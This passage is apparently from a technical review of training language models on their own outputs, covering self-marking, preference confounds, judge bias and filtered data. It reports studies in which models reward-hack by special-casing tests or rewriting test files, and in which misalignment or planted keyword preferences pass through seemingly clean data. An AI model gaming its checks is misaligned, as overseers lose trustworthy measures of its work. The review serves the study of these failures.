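minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. An even split earns the full reward and unanimity earns nothing. A hard question can split the answers, but so can an ambiguous one, and the reward is the same. The penalty for repetition has its own gap, since it compares wording within a single batch. *R-Diverse* points out that questions can look different and still need the same reasoning, or come back in a later round.

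The second copy then trains on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agreed, with the most common answer as the label. This filter removes many hopeless questions. It also removes those where eight or more answers agreed, which probably have the most reliable labels.

The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to about 49 over three rounds. With an untrained question-writer, the score reached 45.0, so training the writer accounts for more than half of the gain. After a fourth round, the score fell to 46.5.

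Meanwhile the labels became less accurate. Using GPT-4o's answers as the truth, Huang and colleagues found that 79% of the labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which used answers checked by people, reports a similar fall, from 83% to 65% over five rounds, in a loop where the model wrote questions freely. Accuracy on separate validation problems peaked in the third round.

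### Better models and easier tasks

A model's score on tasks it wrote itself can change because the model changed or because the tasks did. Huang and colleagues tested solvers from different rounds on the same questions, which makes it possible to distinguish the two causes.

| | First-round questions | Third-round questions |
|---|---|---|
| First-round solver | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| Third-round solver | 61.0% | 50.5% |

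On the newest questions of its own round, the solver fell from 59.0% to 50.5%. That looks like a decline, but on either fixed set the later solver did slightly better. The questions had simply become harder. (With 200 questions in each set, the improvements of 2 and 3.5 points could themselves be chance.)

A solver's score on self-generated tasks can rise without the solver improving. Suppose a solver gets 90% of easy tasks right and 30% of hard ones, and the proposer raises the share of easy tasks from half to four-fifths. The score rises from 60% to 78%, although the solver hasn't changed. If answers are graded by agreement, the score can rise even while the solver gets worse.

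A fixed test set with answers from outside the loop solves both problems, because neither the questions nor the marking can drift, but it still has to measure the right ability. When Pu and colleagues let 40% of the bad programs through their filter, accuracy at predicting program output fell to 0.4%. The average over a broader mix of tests was 33%, slightly higher than at the start, so a developer looking only at that average would have missed the drop.

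### How close self-marking comes to an answer key

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared self-marking with correct marking on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged them repeatedly. Training then made the solutions it had accepted more likely than those it had rejected. In the comparison runs, the solutions were judged against the answer key instead.

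Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 31.0% on puzzles with two to eight people before training. One round of training on puzzles with two or three people raised its score to 40.7% when it marked its own answers and 46.6% when the answer key was used. Qi and colleagues then added a second stage with four or five people per puzzle and tried every combination of markers.

| First stage marked by | Second stage marked by | Final accuracy |
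|---|---|---|
| The model | The model | 44.8% |
| The answer key | The model | 48.0% |
| The model | The answer key | 53.3% |
| The answer key | The answer key | 53.3% |

When the model marked all its own answers, it achieved about 62% of the gain it made when they were all marked with the answer key. When the harder puzzles were marked with the key, the result was the same whether the easier ones had been marked with the key or by the model. The self-marked figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of several confidence thresholds for the model's verdicts, and picking the best threshold requires correct answers.

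A closed loop can't add information on its own. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) also argues this. These gains may therefore be sharpening, in which the model more reliably produces answers it could already reach. Qi and colleagues found that pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, barely changed.

The gap nearly closed for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, which reached 52.8% after learning from its own revised solutions, compared with 53.6% with the answer key. But the run with the key appears not to have used revisions, so revision may have raised the self-marked score. A run with both the key and revisions would show whether the larger model's marking is almost as good as the key.

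### Collapse with correct marks

A model's performance can rise and then collapse even when it doesn't mark its own work, so this pattern doesn't prove that self-marking was at fault. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems and used an external program to mark the solutions. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

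That was one run, but shorter runs repeated with several random seeds also rose and fell. They ended about 17 points below their peak, both with a basic form of reinforcement learning and with GRPO. So when a self-marked run collapses, the training procedure may also be a cause. This makes the comparison with an answer key by He et al. valuable, because it changed only the marks.

### Questions about documents

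To teach a model a document's contents, developers often have a model write questions about the text and answer them from it. Often nothing checks the questions and answers. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) examined which passages these questions use. They used five types of prompt to have two Qwen3 models write thousands of questions and other requests about research papers and medical records, then traced each one to its supporting passage.

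Coverage grew quickly and then levelled off at 75% to 94% of the text, depending on the documents and the model. Further questions mostly drew on passages already used. Changing the type of prompt increased coverage less than one might hope. On the shortest collection, a single paper, any two prompt types shared 55% to 68% of the text that either used.

High total coverage explains only some of this overlap. If five prompt types each covered the same number of passages independently, reaching 93% in total would take only about 41% each, and any two would share about 26%. The actual overlap is more than twice that, so the prompt types must tend to cover many of the same passages and miss many of the same ones.

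Layout affects which passages a model writes questions about. A banner above a dull paragraph, calling it the most important passage, raised that paragraph's share of the questions from 25% to 36%. Scraps of web-page code, like those left behind by careless cleaning, drew between 53% and 85% of the questions, averaged over six models. Assigning each question to a particular sentence cut this share to between 17% and 53%.

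Alimaskina and colleagues measured the questions but not what a model learned from them. *AFCS* (2026) also tests what models learn, using a method that picks a fact before the model writes about it. The method covered more of the source facts, and models trained on the resulting text improved most on questions about rare and moderately well-known subjects. That fits the idea that models miss facts because nobody asked about them, but the method also changed the text in other ways, and *AFCS* describes its evidence linking coverage to learning as indirect.

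## Preference data built from the model's own answers

When a judge compares two answers, the verdict records which one won but not why. If the model being trained wrote both answers, its habits determine which features appear together. If its good answers tend to mention goblins, the judge will seem to favour answers that mention goblins.

### What the comparisons leave open

The usual way to model such verdicts dates from 1952 and takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), and assumes that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

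P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded verdicts as likely as possible, which means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Fitting a reward model to preference data is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves those differences unchanged, so the data can't determine the overall level of reward for that prompt. This is harmless because the policy only has to choose among answers to the same prompt.

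The gap is more serious when two features always differ together. Suppose the reward is a·q + b·m, where q is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and m is 1 if the answer contains some irrelevant marker and 0 otherwise. If every comparison pairs a good answer that has the marker with a bad answer that doesn't, the reward difference is always a + b, and the likelihood depends only on this sum. If the good answer wins 88% of the time, a + b is about 2. The judge may care only about quality (a = 2, b = 0), only about the marker (a = 0, b = 2), or about both, or may dislike the marker (a = 3, b = −1). More comparisons of this kind would determine only the sum, which is a case of partial identification.

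Training still produces one particular pair of weights. If both start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at a = b = 1. The reward model then gives the marker half the credit because of how the training works, regardless of how much weight the judge gives it.

### Which added pairs separate the two

One other kind of comparison is enough to determine the two unknown weights, because it supplies a second equation. The table shows how often the first answer in each pair would win under three explanations that fit the original data equally well.

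| First answer against second | What the win rate reveals | Only quality counts | Both count equally | Only the marker counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and marked, bad and unmarked (the original pairs) | a + b | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Good, bad, neither marked | a | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Equally good, only the first marked | b | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Good and unmarked, bad and marked | a − b | 88% | 50% | 12% |

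These pairs identify the judge's weights only if the judge picks the winners. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes *tie training*, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant features and picks the winners at random. This pushes b towards zero without measuring it, which makes sense if the developer is sure that the feature shouldn't count.

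One test of the method used a language model that chose between two made-up hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as the building's age were only correlated with quality. After ordinary training, the model was 92% accurate on data with the original correlations but only 64% accurate when they were reversed. Adding ties to the training data kept accuracy at 92% on the original data and raised it to 87% on the reversed data.

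Moya and colleagues also prove that, even with unlimited data, a reward model generally gives some weight to irrelevant features that are more common among winners or correlated with quality. The theorem excludes features that always vary together, and the result has an important exception. If the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry formula on quality alone, and the reward model can measure quality perfectly, the two effects cancel and the marker's weight goes to zero. So when the marker and quality don't always vary together, a lasting bias needs a further cause. The judges may like the marker, or the reward model may measure quality poorly and use the marker as a proxy.

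The second cause limits what ties can do, because someone has to decide which answers are equally good. In the discussion of the forum post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, the reply to one such objection concedes that ties can't take a model beyond the best available measure of quality. Ties can still reduce the model's reliance on cruder measures.

Some ties also help much more than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) shows that a model learns nothing from a tie if it is already indifferent between the two answers. On a similar hotel task, 500 ties chosen because the model had a strong preference gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. Both studies built their ties from features they controlled, but changing one feature of ordinary prose without affecting its quality is much harder.

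*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the factors behind the intended preferences can be recovered from data even when nobody has measured the irrelevant factors. The proof relies on assumptions about how the text arises. Those assumptions have to rule out the case where the intended and irrelevant factors always occur together, because the data would then be the same whichever factors explained the preferences.

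### A planted correlation

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested what happens when a model's good answers contain an irrelevant marker. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its better answers tended to contain a keyword and its worse ones didn't. This model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt became a training pair.

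A marked answer beat an unmarked one in 41.21% of the pairs, and the reverse happened in 0.12%. When people judged answers to 1,000 prompts, the corresponding figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1, the judge, preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its verdicts preferred the answer with the keyword in 76.9% of content-matched pairs, so it had learned nearly the opposite of the judge's preference.

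Hahm and colleagues then trained the policy with PPO and, separately, with DPO. PPO is a reinforcement learning method, and here the reward model supplied the scores. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, needs no reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with β·log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), where π₀ is the model before training, and fits the policy directly to the verdicts. Under both methods, the share of answers containing the keyword rose from 0.194 to 1.00. Answer quality also rose, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought the training had succeeded.

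The simple algebra doesn't fully explain this, because in about 59% of the pairs both answers or neither had the keyword, and those pairs carry information about quality alone. The reward model could in principle have used them to separate the weights. One likely reason it didn't is that a keyword is far easier to detect than quality, and almost no pair penalised relying on it.

The keyword could also spread without a biased reward model. Hahm and colleagues used four outside reward models for *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. All four preferred unmarked text when content was matched. The marked share still rose with N because the policy's good answers were the marked ones, so selecting for quality also selected for the keyword, as the covariance formula describes.

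To isolate the effect of the reward model, they used the biased preference data to train two other models that had no link between keyword and quality. The marked share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. With 500 test prompts, the second rise is close to what chance could produce. Both rises are far smaller than the rise to 100%, which suggests that the policy's own link between keyword and quality caused much of that rise, though the models and stopping points also differed.

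Going from one sample to 16 raised the share of marked answers from 11.0% to 33.2% when they were only slightly better than unmarked ones, but didn't raise it when they were no better. This is the most direct evidence that the correlation between marking and quality caused the increase. The comparison used only best-of-N sampling, though, so PPO and DPO might respond differently to a weak correlation.

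### Remedies that cost quality

Hahm and colleagues tried three published methods for making reward models more robust. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. Under PPO, the keyword still appeared in every answer, while the trained policy won over 90% of comparisons with the original model. InfoRM, which is designed to discard information irrelevant to the verdicts, limited the keyword to 59% of answers, but the win rate was only 64%, where 50% would mean no improvement. RRM, which adds pairs in which the losing answer comes from a different prompt, limited the keyword to 67% of answers and reached a win rate of 70%.

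A further experiment collected new comparisons from the trained policy and refitted the reward model over five rounds. By the fifth round, the keyword was spreading much more slowly because both answers in most pairs already contained it, so those pairs provided no evidence for or against it. Quality also improved more slowly.

This trade-off is expected when nearly all of a model's good answers contain the keyword, because discouraging the keyword also discourages good answers. None of these remedies adds pairs of answers that have the same content but differ in the marker. Even those pairs would fix only the reward model, and the policy would still need to learn to write good answers without the keyword, for instance from its own answers rewritten to remove it.

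Detection didn't work well either. Hahm and colleagues looked for prompts whose answers fell into two distinct groups, one with higher rewards, but 56% of the prompts they flagged were false alarms.

### How often it happens unplanned

The researchers planted this correlation, and they say it is an open question whether similar ones arise in ordinary training. When 5% of the pairs in an otherwise ordinary dataset had a marked winner and an unmarked loser, best-of-N sampling amplified the keyword about as much as with the full planted data. So a natural correlation could matter without being common, if it were equally one-sided.

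The natural correlations that people have measured are much less one-sided than the one in the planted data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer used list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4%. In the planted data, when only one answer was marked, it won 99.7% of the time.

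But reward models can exaggerate a mild imbalance. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest the same. Across these pairs, the added features correlated on average at −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with the reward models' preferences.

Other studies find similar surface clues. *UNMASK* (2026), an automatic search for such shortcuts, found that length or formatting predicted the preferred answer in parts of RewardBench 2, a preference benchmark. None of its 95 candidate features reliably predicted the preferred answer in the part that tests precise instruction-following. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) lists fragmentary paragraphs and blank lines as some of the strongest single predictors of crowd verdicts on short stories. It also warns of a form of the identification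 problem, since statistically removing such features also removes any real quality that accompanies them.

Preference datasets are more worrying when the preferred answers come from one model and the rejected answers from another, because every habit that distinguishes the two models is then correlated with being preferred. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models learned a tendency to agree with users from neutral preference data, in experiments that included pairs of this kind. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that training on human preferences may cause models to overuse certain words, but notes that earlier work had produced no conclusive evidence of this.

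This evidence shows that irrelevant features often predict which answer is preferred. A developer would need to know how often a harmful habit correlates with quality in a model's own answers, which the evidence doesn't measure.

### When a model is the judge

In 2022 Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, which replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to written principles, and developers fine-tuned it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers to supply the preference data for reinforcement learning. In *self-rewarding* training, which Yuan and colleagues at Meta described in 2024, the same model wrote several answers and scored them. Developers then trained it on the resulting pairs with DPO and repeated the process.

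If the same model writes and judges the answers, it may rate its own writing habits highly. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers isn't enough to show this bias because, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes, a strong model may win often because its answers are better.

Even when the judge's own answer is worse, a vote for it may not show self-preference, because a model that couldn't answer a question may also be bad at judging it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added the missing control by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measuring how often the judge voted for it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own inferior answers an average vote probability of 62.0% and other models' inferior answers about 43%,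 which leaves only 19 points as possible self-preference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same control reduced possible self-preference from 35.5% to almost nothing.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. That average includes judges that favoured other models' answers over their own, so it understates self-preference in some models, such as the larger Qwen models.

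Authorship labels can themselves bias judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a task with no correct answer. Judges gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, even when the labels were false. Self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had made each choice, so a developer can avoid this bias by hiding authorship.

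### Judges that favour their students

Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't help if the judge responds to the style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that rate student models trained on a related model's answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another.

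The *preference leakage score* measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this percentage over both judges. It was 23.6% and 27.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% and 21.9% for Llama and Gemini, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. All the large scores involve Gemini, so leakage may depend on how much the two judges' preferences differ. Because the score compares judges only with each other, it doesn't show which one is closer to human opinion.

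Li and colleagues then varied the connection between teacher and judge, using one student model with GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Connection between the model that wrote the data and the judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

A judge's style can remain almost as strong after an extra generation of training. When the related model only chose between answers for DPO instead of writing them, the score was 5.2%. This suggests that students pick up more of a model's preferences from its text than from its choices, although DPO may also have changed the students less.

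The judges did no better than guessing when asked to recognise their students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore had detectable styles, which apparently influenced the judges even though they couldn't identify them. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and between Llama and Gemini from 18.8% to 14.6%. The rewriting may have worked partly by giving every answer the rewriter's style.

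In a separate test against human verdicts, paraphrasing didn't reduce the bias. The best remedy adjusted the judge's scores using a held-out set of examples, which cut the gap between errors in favour of the related student and errors against it from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Without a correction like this, a student's rising score from a related judge may mean only that the student now writes more like the models in the judge's family.

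### Counterfactual pairs as a partial repair

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair reward models with new pairs. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to include it, keeping the original winner as the preferred answer. These pairs belong to the last row of the earlier table, where the better answer lacks the feature and the worse one has it.

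*Miscalibration* here is the share of test pairs on which a reward model disagreed with the majority of three people. After fine-tuning on the new pairs, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general benchmark. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points.

After the repair, miscalibration rose for two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. With 100 test pairs per feature, noise may explain part of these small rises, but the new training pairs are also a plausible cause. Before the repair, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery slightly less. The answer with the feature always lost in the new pairs, so training on them pushed down weights that were not too high. Before the repair, having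 people compare answers with equal content, one with lists and one without, would have measured how much weight lists should have.

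## What filtered data still carries from the prompt and model that produced it

Developers often filter model-written data to remove whatever they don't want the next model to learn. Even if a filter catches every answer in which the model cheated, the remaining answers still reflect that model and the instructions it was given, and the next model can pick up traits from either.

### A cause the learner can't see

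*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains the problem with a simple game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model then learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

Every opened box in the records contains the prize, so the model learns that opening either box 1 or box 2 leads to a prize with certainty. That prediction is correct for the expert, whose choice was evidence of where the prize was. When the model plays the game itself, it can only pick a box at random, but it still predicts a prize with certainty because it treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence.

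The location of the prize is a confounder, because it affects both the expert's choice and the contents of the opened box. Let θ be the location, a the opened box and o its contents. *Conditioning* on the choice gives

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ | a),

where the sum runs over both locations. *Intervening*, written do(a), means setting the choice from outside, without knowledge of θ. The choice then carries no information about the location, so

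P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ).

For the prize, the first formula gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½. The model can't compute the second, an example of *back-door adjustment*, from the records because nothing in them reveals that θ exists. If the records included θ, the two calculations would agree.

When a developer has a model write answers under a system prompt and removes the prompt before training, the answers still reflect instructions that the next model can't see. That model learns to write text that only made sense given those instructions. Once it has written some of this text itself, it may also continue as if the instructions applied.

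### Honest answers that teach cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout (2025) tested what happens when the hidden instructions encourage cheating but all the answers are honest. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which counted as a hack. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, 28% of its answers were hacks.

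The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and, if any were honest, kept one of those at random. After further checks, 146 examples remained. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples both with the system prompt and with it removed, then tested the resulting models on new problems of the same kind.

Hacking fell when the prompt was kept in the training data, as one would expect from training on honest answers. But it rose above the original model's rate when the prompt was removed, even though no training example contained a hack. Azarbal and colleagues call this change of prompt *re-contextualization*.

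The likely explanation is the reasoning before each program. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. The filter checked only whether the final program was a hack, so this reasoning stayed in the data.

A feature's frequency in filtered data can differ from the original model's for two reasons. Let E₀ be an average over the model's answers without the special prompt and E₁ an average with it. If a filter accepts answers with probability a, and A is the average acceptance rate under the special prompt, then

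change in target frequency = (E₁[f] − E₀[f]) + Cov₁(a, f)/A.

The first term is the prompt's effect, and the second is the filter's effect, which is familiar from rejection sampling. Suppose that without the special prompt 10% of answers are aimed at passing the tests, that with it 40% are, and that the filter cuts this to 32%. The filter lowers the share by 8 points, as intended, but the prompt has already raised it by 30.

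Whether training then increases hacking depends on how often test-focused reasoning ends in a hack. If a model starts with this reasoning in 10% of its answers and half of those answers are hacks, its hack rate is 5%. Training might raise the share of answers with this reasoning to 30% and lower the share of those that are hacks to 30%, for a hack rate of 9%. But a model that already reasons this way in 80% of its answers starts with a hack rate of 40%, and the same training would probably reduce it.

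The results on other models fit this. The same answers increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had high rates to begin with. But in every case, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

### Objections to the experiment

The most obvious objection is that the filter missed some hacks, but it is unlikely to have missed many. Azarbal and colleagues replied that 146 examples are few enough to check by hand. They read many of them, searched the reasoning for suspicious words, and removed the two or three hacks they found that the automatic judge had missed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

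The filter might also have dropped the problems where hacking comes naturally, leaving those where a model writes about hacking but has no good way to do it. Drawing ten answers per problem reduces this risk, because a problem stays in the data if even one of its answers is honest.

Readers also pointed out that the reasoning was sometimes openly suspicious. In a random sample of ten texts, Azarbal and colleagues considered two suspicious and one borderline. This makes the result less mysterious but doesn't refute it, since the claim was that correct final answers don't guarantee good training data. Training on the programs without the reasoning would show whether the reasoning was the cause. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this test would be valuable but hadn't run it.

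In the post, training on honest answers with the prompt removed produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. The increase in hacking over the original model's rate is better evidence than this comparison, because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks and so partly taught the model to hack on request.

### Changing the prompt on purpose

*Inoculation prompting*, which Wichers and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to contain cheating by adding an instruction to cheat during training. This is the opposite of removing such an instruction, which may spread cheating. The developer tells the model to exploit a loophole during training and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The instruction then accounts for any cheating in training, so training should change the model's default behavior less.

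Researchers have also used recontextualisation as a safeguard. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. The first prompt reduces the number of cheating answers, and the second limits how much the model generalises from those that remain.

One drawback is that answers that cheat despite a prohibition may contain worse reasoning than answers that cheat with permission. An answer in which the model writes "I know I'm not supposed to do this" and then does it anyway is a poor example to imitate under any prompt. Inoculation avoids this problem but produces more cheating answers.

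### A leak of about one per cent

Real filters also let some bad answers through. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much damage those answers can do. In its task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for the solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle, or rewriting the test so that everything passes.

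OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it did in about 1.2% of the kept solutions, or fewer than 200. The researchers fine-tuned other models on this data and then trained them with reinforcement learning, rewarding any solution that passed.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage, but several others did when they were fine-tuned first. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated right after fine-tuning, but it cheated in 96% of its answers after reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated even after reinforcement learning.

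Fine-tuning supplied thousands of honest solutions along with the leak, so comparing runs with and without fine-tuning doesn't isolate the leak's effect. The researchers therefore removed the cheating examples and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Because the datasets were almost identical apart from the leak, this is strong evidence that the leak caused the cheating in this model.

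The way the models cheated also suggests where they learned it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been trained on the leaked examples, almost always rewrote the test, one of the methods o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number instead.

Khalifa and colleagues then fixed the dataset at 2,000 examples and included cheating in 5%, 10% or 20% of them. Three small models generally started cheating sooner when the share of cheating examples was higher. But even contaminated data can reduce cheating somewhat. With 5% cheating examples, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model levelled off at about 19% cheating, compared with about 60% when it had no examples. The 95% without cheating may have kept it on the intended task, though the two experiments weren't designed for this comparison.

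A leak isn't necessary for cheating either. In *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the function that tested its programs in every observed run, without being trained or prompted to do so. A developer who finds cheating after reinforcement learning therefore can't assume that the fine-tuning data was contaminated.

Khalifa and colleagues also compared remedies for cheating. Inoculation prompting nearly eliminated it when they removed the instruction, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. Penalising detected cheating preserved more of the model's ability, and cleaning the data beforehand preserved the most. Cleaning works here because a program can check every solution exactly. It doesn't help when the unwanted trait leaves no visible sign in the data.

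### Preferences carried by numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They made a teacher by giving a language model a system prompt saying that it loved owls. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and discarded any answer that wasn't purely a list in the required format. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining lists and asked it about its favourite animal.

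The student named owls over 60% of the time, versus about 12% in the comparison condition, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The two controls were the original model and a student trained on number lists from a teacher with no system prompt. The second is more important because training on thousands of number lists can change how a model talks about animals even if the teacher has no favourite.

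The effect also occurred with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning. A student became broadly misaligned after training on reasoning from a misaligned teacher, although the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. For number lists, they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

To check whether the filter had missed a subtle reference to the trait, the researchers read many examples and asked language models to detect the trait, without reliable success. Stronger evidence against a hidden reference is that lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the lists contained a hidden reference to owls, other models would probably respond to it too. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained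 both from the same checkpoint.

The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (April 2026), slightly relaxes the condition. It states that the effect occurs only when teacher and student have the same base model or "behaviourally matched" ones. According to Nature Asia, the researchers also caution that favourite animals are simple traits and that more complex ones need further study.

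### Why one small step can't lead away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why shared starting weights matter. Let θ be the starting weights of both teacher and student, and let θ + d be the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. A small d changes the network's output on an input x by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights.

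Suppose the student trains to match the teacher's output by minimising half the squared difference between the two. At the start its error is −Jd, so the gradient is −JᵀJd. A step of size η therefore changes the student's weights by

Δ = η JᵀJd.

The dot product of the student's change with the teacher's is

d · Δ = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the student can't move away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs used for training. This holds for any input x, whether a question about owls or a request for numbers.

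If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on some loss L, then its step is d = −c∇L for some positive c. The student's step Δ changes L by ∇L · Δ = −(d · Δ)/c, which is zero or negative. So the student tends to get better at the trait, even though the trait played no part in its training data.

The argument also works for the usual language-model loss, where the student matches next-token probabilities. The dot product becomes η times the variance of the teacher's score changes across possible next tokens, and a variance can't be negative either.

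A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the network outputs the number w₁ + w₂, and w₂ also controls its preference for owls. The teacher and student both start with both weights at 0. Raising the teacher's w₂ to 0.1 makes it output 0.1, but raising w₁ instead would have produced the same number. Training the student on that output with a step size of 0.5 raises both of its weights to 0.05, which matches the number exactly and slightly increases the student's preference for owls.

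A different network might output w₁ − w₂ instead. Training it to output 0.1 raises w₁ to 0.05 and lowers w₂ to −0.05, which reduces its preference for owls. The same number has the opposite effect because the two networks connect numbers and owls differently.

The theorem covers only one small training step and gives the direction of the change but not its size, which may be negligible. It assumes the student is trained to match the teacher's full output. Training on sampled text does this only on average, and discarding some of the samples removes even that guarantee. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher had a system prompt but the same weights as the student, so d was zero. Cloud and colleagues did find the predicted kind of transfer in a small image classifier, which learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on any digit images or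 on the outputs that represent digits.

### How a prompt can get into the weights

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that does cover prompted teachers. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. The paper's vector for "You love cats" is the model's average activations under the cat prompt minus its average activations under a neutral prompt.

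Adding this vector to a model without the cat prompt produced number lists that transmitted the preference. Removing the vector from a model with the prompt almost eliminated transmission. The student's activations also shifted in a similar direction during training, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. The prompt therefore seems to act largely as a fixed vector added to the activations, which affects both numbers and animal preferences and which the student learns from the numbers. The algebra of the theorem still applies if d is the added vector and the student can learn such a vector.

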